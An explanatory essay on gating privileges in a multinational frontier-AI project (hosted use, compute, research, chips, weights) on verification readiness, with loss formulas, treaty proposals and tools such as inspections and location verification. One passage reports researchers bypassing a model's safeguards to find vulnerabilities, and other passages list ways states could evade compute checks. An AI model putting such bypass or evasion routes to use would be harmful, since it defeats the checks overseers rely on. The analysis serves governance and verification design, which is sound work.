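# Tying membership privileges in a joint AI project to the readiness of verification technology

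## What does it mean to tie membership privileges to verification technology?

A joint AI project is an internationally governed effort to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, in which member states share some of the computing power, research or models. Researchers have outlined such projects modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory; the F-35 fighter programme; and Intelsat, the consortium that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. These outlines often give states unequal rights. For example, a state may be allowed to query a model but not to hold a copy of it. The founders then need a rule for when a state gains more rights. One option is to tie this to the readiness of verification technology, the equipment and methods that other members could use to check what the state does with what it receives.

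Suppose an applicant has kept every promise it made. It has declared its data centres, admitted inspectors, trained no large model without permission and paid its share of the costs. It now asks for a copy of the project's best model to run on its own machines. The members have no complaint about its record, but they refuse because they could not tell whether engineers in that country were retraining the copy for a forbidden purpose. Nobody yet sells equipment that could detect this, so the applicant can do little except wait.

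Companies face a milder form of the same problem. Ammann and Dalrymple point out in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that a developer currently cannot prove to outsiders how it trained a model or what safeguards it built in without giving them full access to the model. They compare the AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when the seller of a lightly driven car had no way to prove it and buyers held back. Like that seller, the refused applicant has no way to prove its claims.

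### Tiers, privileges and verification

Accession is the process by which a state joins the project or moves to a higher tier. A tier is a level of membership with a fixed set of privileges and obligations. There are four kinds of privilege. Computing power means time on the project's chips or permission to buy such chips. Hosted use means sending queries to a model kept in the project's own data centres, usually through an application programming interface (API). Research results include training methods and safety findings. Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. The main reason to place weights in a high tier is that the project cannot recall them once somebody has copied them, whereas it can cut off hosted use within hours.

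Verification means that another party checks whether a state's claim about its AI activity is true. The claim itself, such as a list of data centres, is called a declaration. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) defines the verifiability of an agreement as the extent to which the states involved can determine whether other states are complying. Verifiability is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the available methods as much as on states' honesty, so even a truthful declaration may be very hard to verify.

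### Conduct, calendar and technology

Applicants can meet most entry conditions in international agreements through their own conduct. For example, Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which states could import advanced AI chips in large numbers only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. A state that fell short could change its laws and practices, and the members would then reassess it.

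A fixed date arrives without any party having to satisfy another that a condition has been met. The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets up an interim arrangement and requires definitive ones within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The draft defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts.

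Under a technology condition, the tier opens when a specified verification method is ready, regardless of what the applicant does. For example, the project might let members receive model weights only after a processor that can truthfully report which software it runs has withstood an agreed round of attacks by outside experts. Applicants with good and bad records would wait equally long, unless the project also imposed a conduct condition.

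Conduct conditions and technology conditions are harder to separate in practice than in these definitions, and one word is often enough to blur the distinction. A rule that a state must not have trained a model above a certain size is a conduct condition. A rule that it must *verifiably* not have done so also requires a method of showing compliance. If no such method exists, outsiders cannot tell a state that complied from one that cheated, and the drafters have written a technology condition, perhaps without intending to.

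### Why an applicant cannot meet a technology condition alone

An applicant can pass a law or open a building to inspectors on its own, but verification equipment needs the cooperation of designers, manufacturers, testers and other governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends starting with development and pilot programmes, then having world-class attackers try to break the result, and finally moving to manufacture and adoption. It suggests finding the attackers through an international competition or intelligence agencies. An applicant might pay for a pilot, but it could hardly make a rival's intelligence agency test the device, let alone announce that it had failed to break in.

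The testing is this severe because a treaty has to cope with a government that directs its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users to deceive the verifier together. Ordinary computer security protects a customer from a thief or a dishonest cloud company. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the problems specific to coordinated deception by a government had received little or no work as of early 2025. The paper lists two small, partial exceptions, which were $4.1 million in research grants in 2024 for one family of designs and an expected $2–10 million, announced in 2025, for functions built into AI hardware.

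States would also have to trust the finished device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, examine a proposed processor that would sit beside an AI chip and make checkable claims about the chip's behaviour. They write that before states could rely on it, an international body would have to settle on a common design, oversee production, and keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and relevant data centres. Governments that suspected a hidden weakness might insist on designing the device jointly from scratch, or on using two security processors, one from each bloc, that lock the machine whenever their outputs disagree. A device made by the applicant alone would meet none of these requirements, since the other states want to check the applicant's claims.

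An applicant may have to wait on others even when a verification method is nearly finished. For example, the project might want proof that the model a state deploys is the one that evaluators tested. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's operator, can compute a short fingerprint of the weights and code at each stage. Matching fingerprints show that nobody swapped the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this method is one to four years away and calls the technology very close to production, but leaves open whether the protected areas on existing AI chips can become secure enough. If they cannot, the applicant has to wait for a new generation of chips; otherwise, it might be able to use machines it already owns.

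The condition could still be met despite these estimates. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made serious efforts, and that existing hardware is enough for some agreements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that physical inspection and power monitoring can be deployed now, but that the mechanisms treaty verification needs most, such as metering on the chip and proof of how a developer trained a model, are still in research and development. In both assessments, when the technology will be ready depends on investment, and a small applicant controls very little of that investment.

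The members could develop the verification technology themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a project run by the US government alone include a dedicated programme to develop verification technology and pursue international collaboration on standards. A joint project could adopt the idea fairly easily, but the timetable would then be controlled by states that already have the privilege and may be in no hurry to extend it.

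### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

The most detailed proposal for a joint project comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its author calls the note work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but it includes a plain-English treaty, so readers can see which clauses would need checking.

Nine states would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the supply of chips. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Countries "in good standing" would share 10%, half of it split equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages to later members. China and large companies could join on those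 terms, though companies would have no vote.

Votes are allocated by equity, so the United States could settle most matters alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include releasing a model's weights and ruling on whether a non-member is in good standing. The same majorities could also exclude an applicant that had offered the money, accepted the rules, and so met every written condition.

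The arrangement sorts states other than the founders into three tiers. A non-member in good standing gets a fraction of the profits, paid API access to the models the project chooses to open, the right to trade in AI products, and promises that its sovereignty will be respected. A member also gets influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips. A state in bad standing gets none of these benefits and loses all AI-related trade.

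To be in good standing, a state must not have engaged in cyber attacks or other aggression against members, and it must "verifiably" not have tried to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) without permission. That threshold is about fifty times the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Belfield gives for GPT-4. Members accept the same limit. When they get permission to exceed it, they also accept oversight to verify that the new model does not gain the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way.

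The remaining safeguards constrain the United States. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half on the territory of other founders, and leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt its model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them without two-thirds of the founders. The newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, names Shamir's secret sharing as a possible method. In that scheme, the decryption key is the constant term of a random polynomial, here of degree five, and each founder holds one point on the curve. Six points are needed to determine the curve and recover the key, because any five are compatible with every possible key. The scheme protects the weights only in storage. Somebody has to decrypt them to run the model,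 and their security then depends on that of the chips and the building.

At least four of these terms depend on verification. Forethought states the check explicitly for the first two rows below. For the others, the safeguard's purpose implies the check.

| Term | What somebody has to check | If the technology is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Good standing of non-members | No unapproved training run above 10²⁷ FLOP | No provision |
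| Members' approved runs above the threshold | The model does not gain the ability to automate AI research | No provision |
| Dispersed data centres with kill switches | The switches work, and no large data centre lies outside their reach | No provision |
| Weights split among founders | No founder keeps a complete, usable copy | The project goes ahead without the split |

None of them depends on whether technology is ready. The only proviso about technical readiness applies to the split weights, which the founders would adopt "if technically feasible", and it has the opposite effect from a technology condition. If the method is not ready, the project proceeds without the safeguard, whereas under a technology condition it would withhold the privilege. The draft has no rule on the good standing of a state that complied but cannot show it. The matter would presumably go to a vote.

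### The nearest published design, and an alternative

Belfield comes closer to proposing a timetable in which verification and access advance together. His chip agreement begins with unique identifiers and a registry, adds a chain of custody and random audits, then requires security features on the chips, and finally withholds advanced chips from states outside the international agency. He puts the on-chip features third because they take time to develop. He also describes an allied project and considers two ways it could share its model. It could keep the weights and give users in all member countries access through a central API. Or, given "a sufficiently secure information system", it could transfer the weights to licensed bodies in those countries, with monitoring for copying and dangerous retraining, much as a central plant might supply enriched uranium to power stations under inspection.

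Still, these phases describe the order in which governments would build a regime, and no applicant's promotion depends on a phase being complete. Belfield mentions tiers, but models them on the F-35 programme, whose three levels of partner differed in financial contribution, technology transfer and place in the queue. No published proposal appears to set out a full sequence of tiers in which each opens when a named verification method is ready, though the components exist in separate literatures.

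In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes using shares instead of accession, which would avoid much of the problem. One or more companies would develop AGI under the law of a host country, probably the United States, and investors and governments worldwide could buy shares. Conditions on states would play only a minor role. Anyone might buy ordinary shares, but shares with ten or a thousand times the votes might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Bostrom prefers this model partly because property law already exists, while a new treaty organisation might take too long to negotiate.

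A company can give a shareholder profits and votes without knowing what goes on in the shareholder's data centres. The burden of proof shifts towards the host, which has to convince foreign investors that it will not seize the company. Bostrom suggests doing this through public pledges, data centres spread over several jurisdictions and legal obstacles to expropriation. But a share does not entitle its owner to a copy of the model. A government that wanted to run the weights on its own machines would still have to show what it was doing with them.

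## Which claims must be checked before each privilege is granted?

A state that wants a model's weights has to prove more than one that only wants to send queries. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists sharing research, sharing chips, giving access to computing power, giving API access and transferring a completed model as separate kinds of agreement. It concludes that the main limit on all of them is whether the receiving state can credibly show that it will not use what it receives against the sender. The state would have to show different things for each privilege, and the project's options if the state broke its word would also differ.

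### The claims behind each privilege

| Privilege | Claims a verifier must confirm | Can the project withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted use of a model | Who sends the queries; what they do with the answers | Yes, within hours, though the user keeps earlier answers |
| Rented computing power | Who the customer is; what the job computes; how much the customer rents elsewhere | Yes, though the customer may already have taken away a finished model |
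| Chips on the applicant's soil | How many there are and where; who uses them; what they compute | In part |
| Research results | Who has seen them; whether a reader passed them on | No, but most of them lose value with age |
| Model weights | Where every copy is; whether anyone made another; whether anyone retrained one | No |

With hosted use, the project owns the machines and can read every query, so the claims that are difficult to check are about who is sending them. In September 2025 the US developer Anthropic barred any company under majority Chinese ownership or control from using its Claude models, wherever it was based. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*, no provider had previously cut off customers pre-emptively because of who owned them. Anthropic had not said how it would enforce the rule through cloud resellers, which sell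 access to their own customers. A joint project that served its members through national cloud companies would have the same problem, because it would have to take each company's word for who its customers were.

A provider of rented computing power knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but not necessarily for what. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes an arrangement in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The computing provider would check that notification before granting access to a large number of chips. The brief also notes that renting capacity in another jurisdiction is a way around checks based on where chips are. A customer could also split one large job among several providers, each of which would see only a small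 one, so the verifier needs to know the customer's total use across all providers.

When the chips are in the applicant's territory, the provider also lacks its own records. Location verification times a chip's answers to signed messages, which gives evidence of where the chip is. Recomputation repeats a sample of recorded work on trusted machines, which helps check what the chips compute. Neither method identifies the people using the chips.

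When the project shares research, it wants to know who has seen a result and whether anyone passed it on, but no instrument records what a scientist says to a colleague. The applicant wants to know that the result is authentic and that the project has held nothing back. To check, the applicant could replicate the work, question the researchers or compare the findings with those of its own intelligence service. But *Verification for International AI Governance* warns that it may be impossible to establish that the shared research is complete, because secret, undeclared research may exist. If a tier promised "all safety research", the applicant therefore could not check whether the project had kept that promise.

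For model weights, the verifier has to confirm that no one has made unauthorised copies. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so finding the authorised copy in place doesn't show whether others exist. Monitoring the data that leaves the building helps, but a determined operator might still hide information in the last digits of timestamps or other numbers that an inspector would take for noise.

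The UN brief lists five things a verifier could check: the amount of computing power, its location, the data used in training, whether a system follows declared protocols, and whether a particular industry uses it. These match the claims about computing power and chips fairly well. The list does not include who has read a piece of research or whether anyone has copied a set of weights.

### Two formulas for expected loss

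Suppose that a member abuses a privilege with probability *q*. If the project can withdraw the privilege, harm accumulates at a rate of *r* per month until somebody detects the abuse and cuts the member off, *T* months after it began. The expected loss is then about

*q* × *r* × *T*.

Halving the time to detection and cut-off halves the loss.

If the project cannot withdraw the privilege, the harm continues after detection. Let *L* be the whole loss that follows from a successful abuse, and *p* the chance that some safeguard prevents it. The expected loss is

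*q* × (1 − *p*) × *L*.

This expression does not include the time to detection. Members who learn after a month that a state has copied the weights are in much the same position as members who learn it after a year.

The following numbers are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary. A member has a one-in-ten chance of abusing whatever it receives. If it abuses hosted use, it does 10 units of harm a month, and the project takes six months to notice and respond. The expected loss is 0.1 × 10 × 6 = 6 units. Better monitoring that shortens the six months to one reduces the expected loss to 1 unit. If the same member abuses the weights, it does 1,000 units of harm in total, and safeguards stop half of all attempts, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50 units. Better monitoring doesn't change this. The safeguards would have to stop 95% of attempts to reduce the expected loss to 5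 units.

The two kinds of privilege therefore need different conditions on verification technology. For hosted use or rented computing power, the founders could specify a detection time, such as one month. For access to weights, they would have to specify how often a safeguard must hold against a capable attacker. A rule that granted access to weights once monitoring equipment was ready would be based on detection time instead of the safeguard's reliability.

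A high value of *p* is also hard to reach. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found that preventing well-resourced states from stealing weights may be impossible without a government's help. In a joint project, the government that guards the building may be the one that tries to steal the weights. Trusted execution environments are meant to raise *p* in that situation, but according to the UN brief, the confidential computing features on recent chips, which use these environments, are unlikely to be secure against every state.

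*Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that serious effort could make rules on data-centre computations verifiable within a few years. It rates transfers of knowledge and resources as verifiable provided that the sender finds the risk of misuse tolerable, and this rating is the same today as after five years of serious effort. According to the report, better digital tools would probably help such transfers only marginally. If that is right, several years of work on verification would help much more with privileges that depend on what chips compute than with those that depend on what a recipient does with something it already has.

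### How the order of privileges follows

Chips on the applicant's soil fit neither formula exactly. The project cannot send bailiffs to collect them, but it can stop deliveries and support, and it may be able to disable some of the chips remotely. Suppose that after *T* months it recovers or disables a share *s* of the computing power, while the rest keeps running until it is obsolete, *H* months after the abuse began. The expected loss is

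*q* × *r* × [*T* + (1 − *s*) × (*H* − *T*)].

If the project can disable everything (*s* = 1), this becomes *q* × *r* × *T*, the formula for a privilege that it can withdraw. If it can disable nothing (*s* = 0), *T* cancels out and the loss is *q* × *r* × *H*, the formula for an irrevocable privilege with no safeguard, where the whole loss *L* equals *r* × *H*. So *s* measures how reversible a privilege is.

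The next table applies the formulas to all five privileges, again using invented numbers. For each privilege, *q* is 0.1 and the members have agreed to tolerate an expected loss of 5 units.

| Privilege | Invented values | Expected loss | A change that would bring it to 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | *r* = 10, *T* = 1 | 1 | None needed |
| Rented computing power | *r* = 20, *T* = 2 | 4 | None needed |
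| Research results | *p* = 0.2, *L* = 200 | 16 | A 12-month delay, if *L* halves every six months |
| Chips on the applicant's soil | *r* = 20, *T* = 3, *s* = 0.5, *H* = 24 | 27 | *T* = 1 and *s* = 0.95 |
| Model weights | *p* = 0.5, *L* = 1,000 | 50 | *p* = 0.95 |

Hosted use and rented computing power would open at once, while research, chips and weights would wait. Slightly different numbers would put chips ahead of research, so the order of those two deserves little confidence. Weights come last because the potential loss is large, the safeguard often fails, and access can't be cut off to limit the damage. The requirements in the last column depend less on the exact numbers. Chips need faster detection and a reliable way to disable them, and weights need prevention.

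For rented computing power, it also matters whether the project detects a forbidden training run before the run ends, which the simple formula leaves out. If a run takes three months and the project notices after one, it can stop the run before the model is finished. After four months, the customer may already have downloaded the finished weights, and ending the rental would prevent only the next run. The founders would therefore want detection to take much less time than the shortest run that worries them.

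### Chips, old research and later penalties

The share *s* of chips that the project can disable depends largely on who controls their licences. Some designs would require a chip to renew a digital licence periodically to keep working. If the applicant runs the licensing system under the verifier's observation, it can leave the agreement and keep full use of its hardware, so *s* is close to zero. If the other members run it, they can disable the chips by refusing to renew the licences. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that a licence check inside the chip might be extremely difficult to defeat, whereas an owner might easily refit hardware whose lock is only on the rack. The members could also divide the power to issue licences among several parties. If all of them had to agree, each would have a veto, and an attacker could end all future licences by destroying one party's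 key.

Chips that the project fails to disable also become less important over time. The UN brief reports that the computing power used to train frontier models doubled roughly every six months for a decade. If that continued, a stock of chips large enough for a frontier training run today would supply one-sixteenth of the computing power needed for such a run two years later. This is a reason to set a limit on *H*, although an old chip can still run a dangerous model that somebody else has trained.

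Research ages in a similar way. In the invented example, a 12-month delay cuts *L* from 200 to 50 and the expected loss from 16 to 4, without any verification equipment. For much research, a calendar condition such as a publication delay may work better than a technology condition. A delay would not work for a finding that stays dangerous, such as a general method for removing a model's safeguards. Other findings may be worth sharing immediately, even with a rival. The United States chose to share permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union to help it centralise control of its arsenal. By the same reasoning, the project could put some safety research in its lowest tier.

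Both formulas treat *q* as fixed, but a state may be less likely to cheat if it expects the members to find out. The UN brief lists deterrence as a function of verification. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state would gain 100 units by copying the weights and would lose 300 through sanctions if the members discovered it. The expected penalty is 60 if the chance of discovery is 20%, which is less than the gain, but it rises to 150 if the chance is 50%, which is more than the gain. If better detection lowers *q* from 0.1 to 0.05, the expected loss on weights falls from 50 to 25. Detection can also reduce *L* a little, because members who know about a stolen model can repair the software it is likely to attack.

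So detection has some value even for weights, but it would be risky to rely on deterrence alone when granting access to them. Deterrence requires the members to identify the culprit and agree to punish it. Their most convenient penalty is to withdraw other privileges, but a state with its own copy of the best model needs those privileges less.

### The withdrawal of hosted access in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models share one underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier with strong safeguards, and had given Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards,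 to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026) confirmed the suspension and called the controls the most significant US step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. US export controls had previously concentrated on chips and the tools behind AI, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*.

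The company could withdraw access quickly but not selectively. The order concerned foreigners, but Americans lost the models too because the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. A joint project that could not tell one member's users from another's would have to either leave an offending member connected or cut off members that had done nothing wrong. Checking who uses a model therefore matters for withdrawing access as well as for granting it.

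The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which had an interest in the matter, says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. If so, the suspension prevented little harm, since *r* should include only harm that a user could not have done without the privilege. The 2025 ban on Chinese-controlled companies may also have prevented little harm. Tom's Hardware reported that within hours of the ban, the Chinese developer Zhipu was offering Claude's customers a toolkit for switching to its own model.

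Anthropic's safeguards acted on both *T* and *p*. It kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks and shut them down, which shortens *T*. In response to the Amazon report, it also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. A provider that hosts the model can do both, so its expected loss is closer to *q* × (1 − *p*) × *r* × *T*, which is a further reason to put hosted use in the lowest tier. But where a single answer could do most of the damage, fast detection comes too late and the provider depends on *p* alone. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal method for defeating such safeguards.

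The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and, Bove (2026) reports, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to secure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Under the terms described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments. Because all these conditions applied to Anthropic, a foreign customer who had used the model properly could do nothing to regain access sooner. An applicant waiting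 on a technology condition is in a similar position.

A privilege that the project can easily withdraw is safer to grant but riskier to depend on, so an applicant may want weights or unlicensed chips instead. Some European lawmakers described the American power to shut off access as a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. Similarly, when the United States considered sharing control technology that would help Pakistan secure its nuclear arsenal, the Pakistani government feared that the equipment might let Washington stop it from using its own weapons. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, no method available at the time could settle whether the equipment gave Washington that power.

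## What can be checked with today's tools?

Several verification tools already exist, mostly because cloud companies, customs officers and electricity suppliers needed them for other purposes. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Samar Ansari of the University of Chester sorts 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. The four-step scale is adapted from the technology readiness levels that engineers use to rate an invention from 1 (an idea) to 9 (in routine service).

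| Step | Readiness level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | A working prototype or a production system exists | Site inspections, coarse power monitoring, analysis of trade data, cloud providers' records |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Engineers have work to do, but no fundamental research | Location verification by software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
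| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches in hardware |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only when several governments sign |

The top step also includes software that can recognise AI training from a machine's activity if the operator cooperates, and three ways of enforcing rules: cutting off cloud customers, export controls, and licensing based on what developers report. The survey's main finding is that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. This finding is based on six mechanisms that the survey puts at the core of a multilateral verification system. Site inspections are ready to deploy now, and controls on chipmaking equipment are partly ready. The other four still require research: on-chip metering,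 proof of training, a processor that keeps checkable records of the chip beside it, and hardware off-switches.

These ratings come from one author's reading of published work. Nobody tested the mechanisms or formally polled experts for the survey, and secret work by chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead. A "deployable" rating means only that a working system exists. A cloud company's billing records meet that standard even though the company could falsify them on its government's orders. This may not matter much in an agreement among allies, but members of a joint project that admits rivals need to know how reliable each tool is when its operator is trying to deceive them.

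### Declarations and trade records

A declaration is the cheapest tool, and most of the others are used to check it. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. One is the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear facility itemises its material by type, quantity, form and location. The AI version would be a confidential list of the chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment in each data centre.

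The IAEA compares such lists with records of what entered and left. For chips, the sum would be

closing stock = opening stock + chips received − chips sent away − chips scrapped.

Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips in January, imports 5,000, resells 1,000 and scraps 500. It should have 13,500 in December. If inspectors find 13,100, then 400 are missing. Nuclear inspectors have to allow for measurement error when they weigh powders and liquids, but chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so the state should be able to account for every one.

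Krawec rates hardware inventories as having low feasibility at present because they need a central body with the power to demand them. She rates voluntary reporting by AI developers as medium. The low rating would matter less to a joint project, which could make reporting a condition of entry and decide how often members report. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, states make formal reports once a year, though they may volunteer information monthly or quarterly. If an applicant declared its chips only once a year, the removal of chips in January might go unnoticed until the following winter, which is far too slow for a tier that relies on early detection.

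Customs and sales records provide an independent figure for the "chips received" entry. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for imports that far exceed the needs of a region's declared data centres. Banks could also flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware. Production is concentrated enough to make this practical, with fewer than two dozen plants making chips at the relevant level of miniaturisation in 2023. But a state can escape the check by making its own chips or collecting older ones, and a buyer can hide behind shell companies. Trade records also contain little information about what happens to chips after delivery.

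### Power, heat and satellite images

A large training run uses so much electricity that outsiders may notice it without anyone's permission. Commercial satellites can pick out objects less than a metre across, including specialised cooling units, and infrared cameras can detect the heat a data centre gives off. Analysts can also use grid data to estimate the data centre's energy use, and from that the amount of computation.

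Some round numbers show what this could catch. Assume that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. A training run at the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold in Forethought's draft treaty would then take

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds.

To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 290,000 chips drawing about 400 megawatts, roughly the output of a mid-sized gas-fired power station. Spreading the work over a year would reduce the power demand to about 110 megawatts, which is still hard to hide.

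The calculation is less reliable in the other direction, from power to computation. An analyst who measures 400 megawatts must guess how efficient the chips are and how much of the time they are busy. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the estimate for the 100 days runs from 2.5 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the analyst can't tell whether the state crossed the threshold. The power may also have gone to climate simulation or financial modelling. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no published study measures how often power data would produce false alarms about AI training.

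Smaller training runs are much harder to see. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used only about 150 kilowatts on average. Wasil and colleagues say larger sites could be hidden by building them underground, pumping their heat into a lake or the sea, or putting them inside a power station. Remote sensing is therefore most useful for finding large undeclared sites, which the members can then ask to inspect.

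### Site inspections

Inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers and look at the cabling that joins chips into a cluster. They don't need to examine everything. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips has gone missing and the inspectors ask to see *n* of them, chosen at random from the declaration, the chance that they find at least one gap is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of a site's declared chips are missing, inspectors who check a random sample of 300 have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the site declared 10,000 chips or 100,000. If only 0.1% are missing, they need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. These figures assume that the operator cannot fake serial numbers or bring in chips from another site during the inspection. Inspecting several sites on the same day would help prevent operators from moving chips between them.

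Counting the equipment during an inspection shows what is present that day, but not how it was used the month before. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect a forbidden training run. Without such logs, inspectors have to rely on the operator's records and staff interviews. Inspections also take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits.

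The survey's "deployable" rating for inspections covers ordinary visits like these. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an auditing framework whose highest level adds short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for active deception. The framework's developers say its highest levels of assurance are not yet feasible. A joint project would want roughly that level of assurance before trusting a rival with its best model.

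### Cloud records and workload classifiers

Cloud providers already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, how the machines are connected, and how much power and bandwidth they consume, because they need this information for billing and fraud detection. A provider could add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approached a threshold, without reading the customer's code. If the project rented out its own machines, it would have complete records for them from the first day.

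However, the records don't cover machines that a state owns or any part of a job that the customer sent to another provider. In theory, a customer could divide BLOOM's training, which took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. The jobs would have to exchange results, which would take extra time and money, but both are falling. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

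Software called a workload classifier can help distinguish AI training from other computing by learning the patterns of power use, network traffic and processor activity that set them apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports work by Heim and colleagues in which classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

Even a classifier that is right 95% of the time, about both training runs and other jobs, would produce many false alarms where training is rare. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were training runs, it would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 50 of the other 990 jobs, so roughly five in six alarms would be false. Investigators could cope with 60 alarms if the provider let them ask questions, but would struggle with 60,000. The classifier also can detect only whether a job is training, not whether the resulting model is forbidden.

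The 95% figure also comes from customers who had no reason to disguise their jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well classifiers work against customers who do. One possible disguise is to make the machines communicate less often. The computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 were spread across several continents and synchronised only once every 38 minutes, whereas machines in ordinary training communicate almost constantly. Until somebody runs such a test, a joint project has little basis for estimating how well classifiers would work on the customers it is worried about.

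### How location verification works

Location verification replaces the operator's word about where a chip is with a measurement.

1. A "landmark" server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature came from that chip's key.
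4. The verifier converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. In a round trip it travels the distance twice, so the chip can be no further away than

distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds) ÷ 2.

If the answer takes 10 milliseconds and the signals travel by cable, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to compute the signature. Radio and laser links carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would use a limit of 1,500 km.

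Even such a wide circle can rule out a country. Suppose an operator declares that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. The nearest part of China, the southern tip of Hainan island, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore. A signed answer within 10 milliseconds would rule out China, because even light could not make that round trip in time. The same method could not distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen. They are about 30 km apart, which changes the round trip by only 0.3 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays can easily be larger. Adding landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

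The operator can make a nearby chip look distant by delaying its answer, which enlarges the circle. But the operator can't make a distant chip look near, because its answer can't arrive sooner than physics allows. Placing a relay beside the server doesn't help, because the relay still has to fetch the signature from the real chip. Replaying old answers also fails, because the server sends a new random number each time. The more serious attack is to extract the key from the chip and install it in another device near the landmark, so the result is only as reliable as the chip's protection of its key.

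*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises an analysis by Brass and Aarne, who estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. They also think that NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, already has protected hardware that could sign the answers. The survey rates the software version as near-term and a strongly tamper-resistant version as still requiring research.

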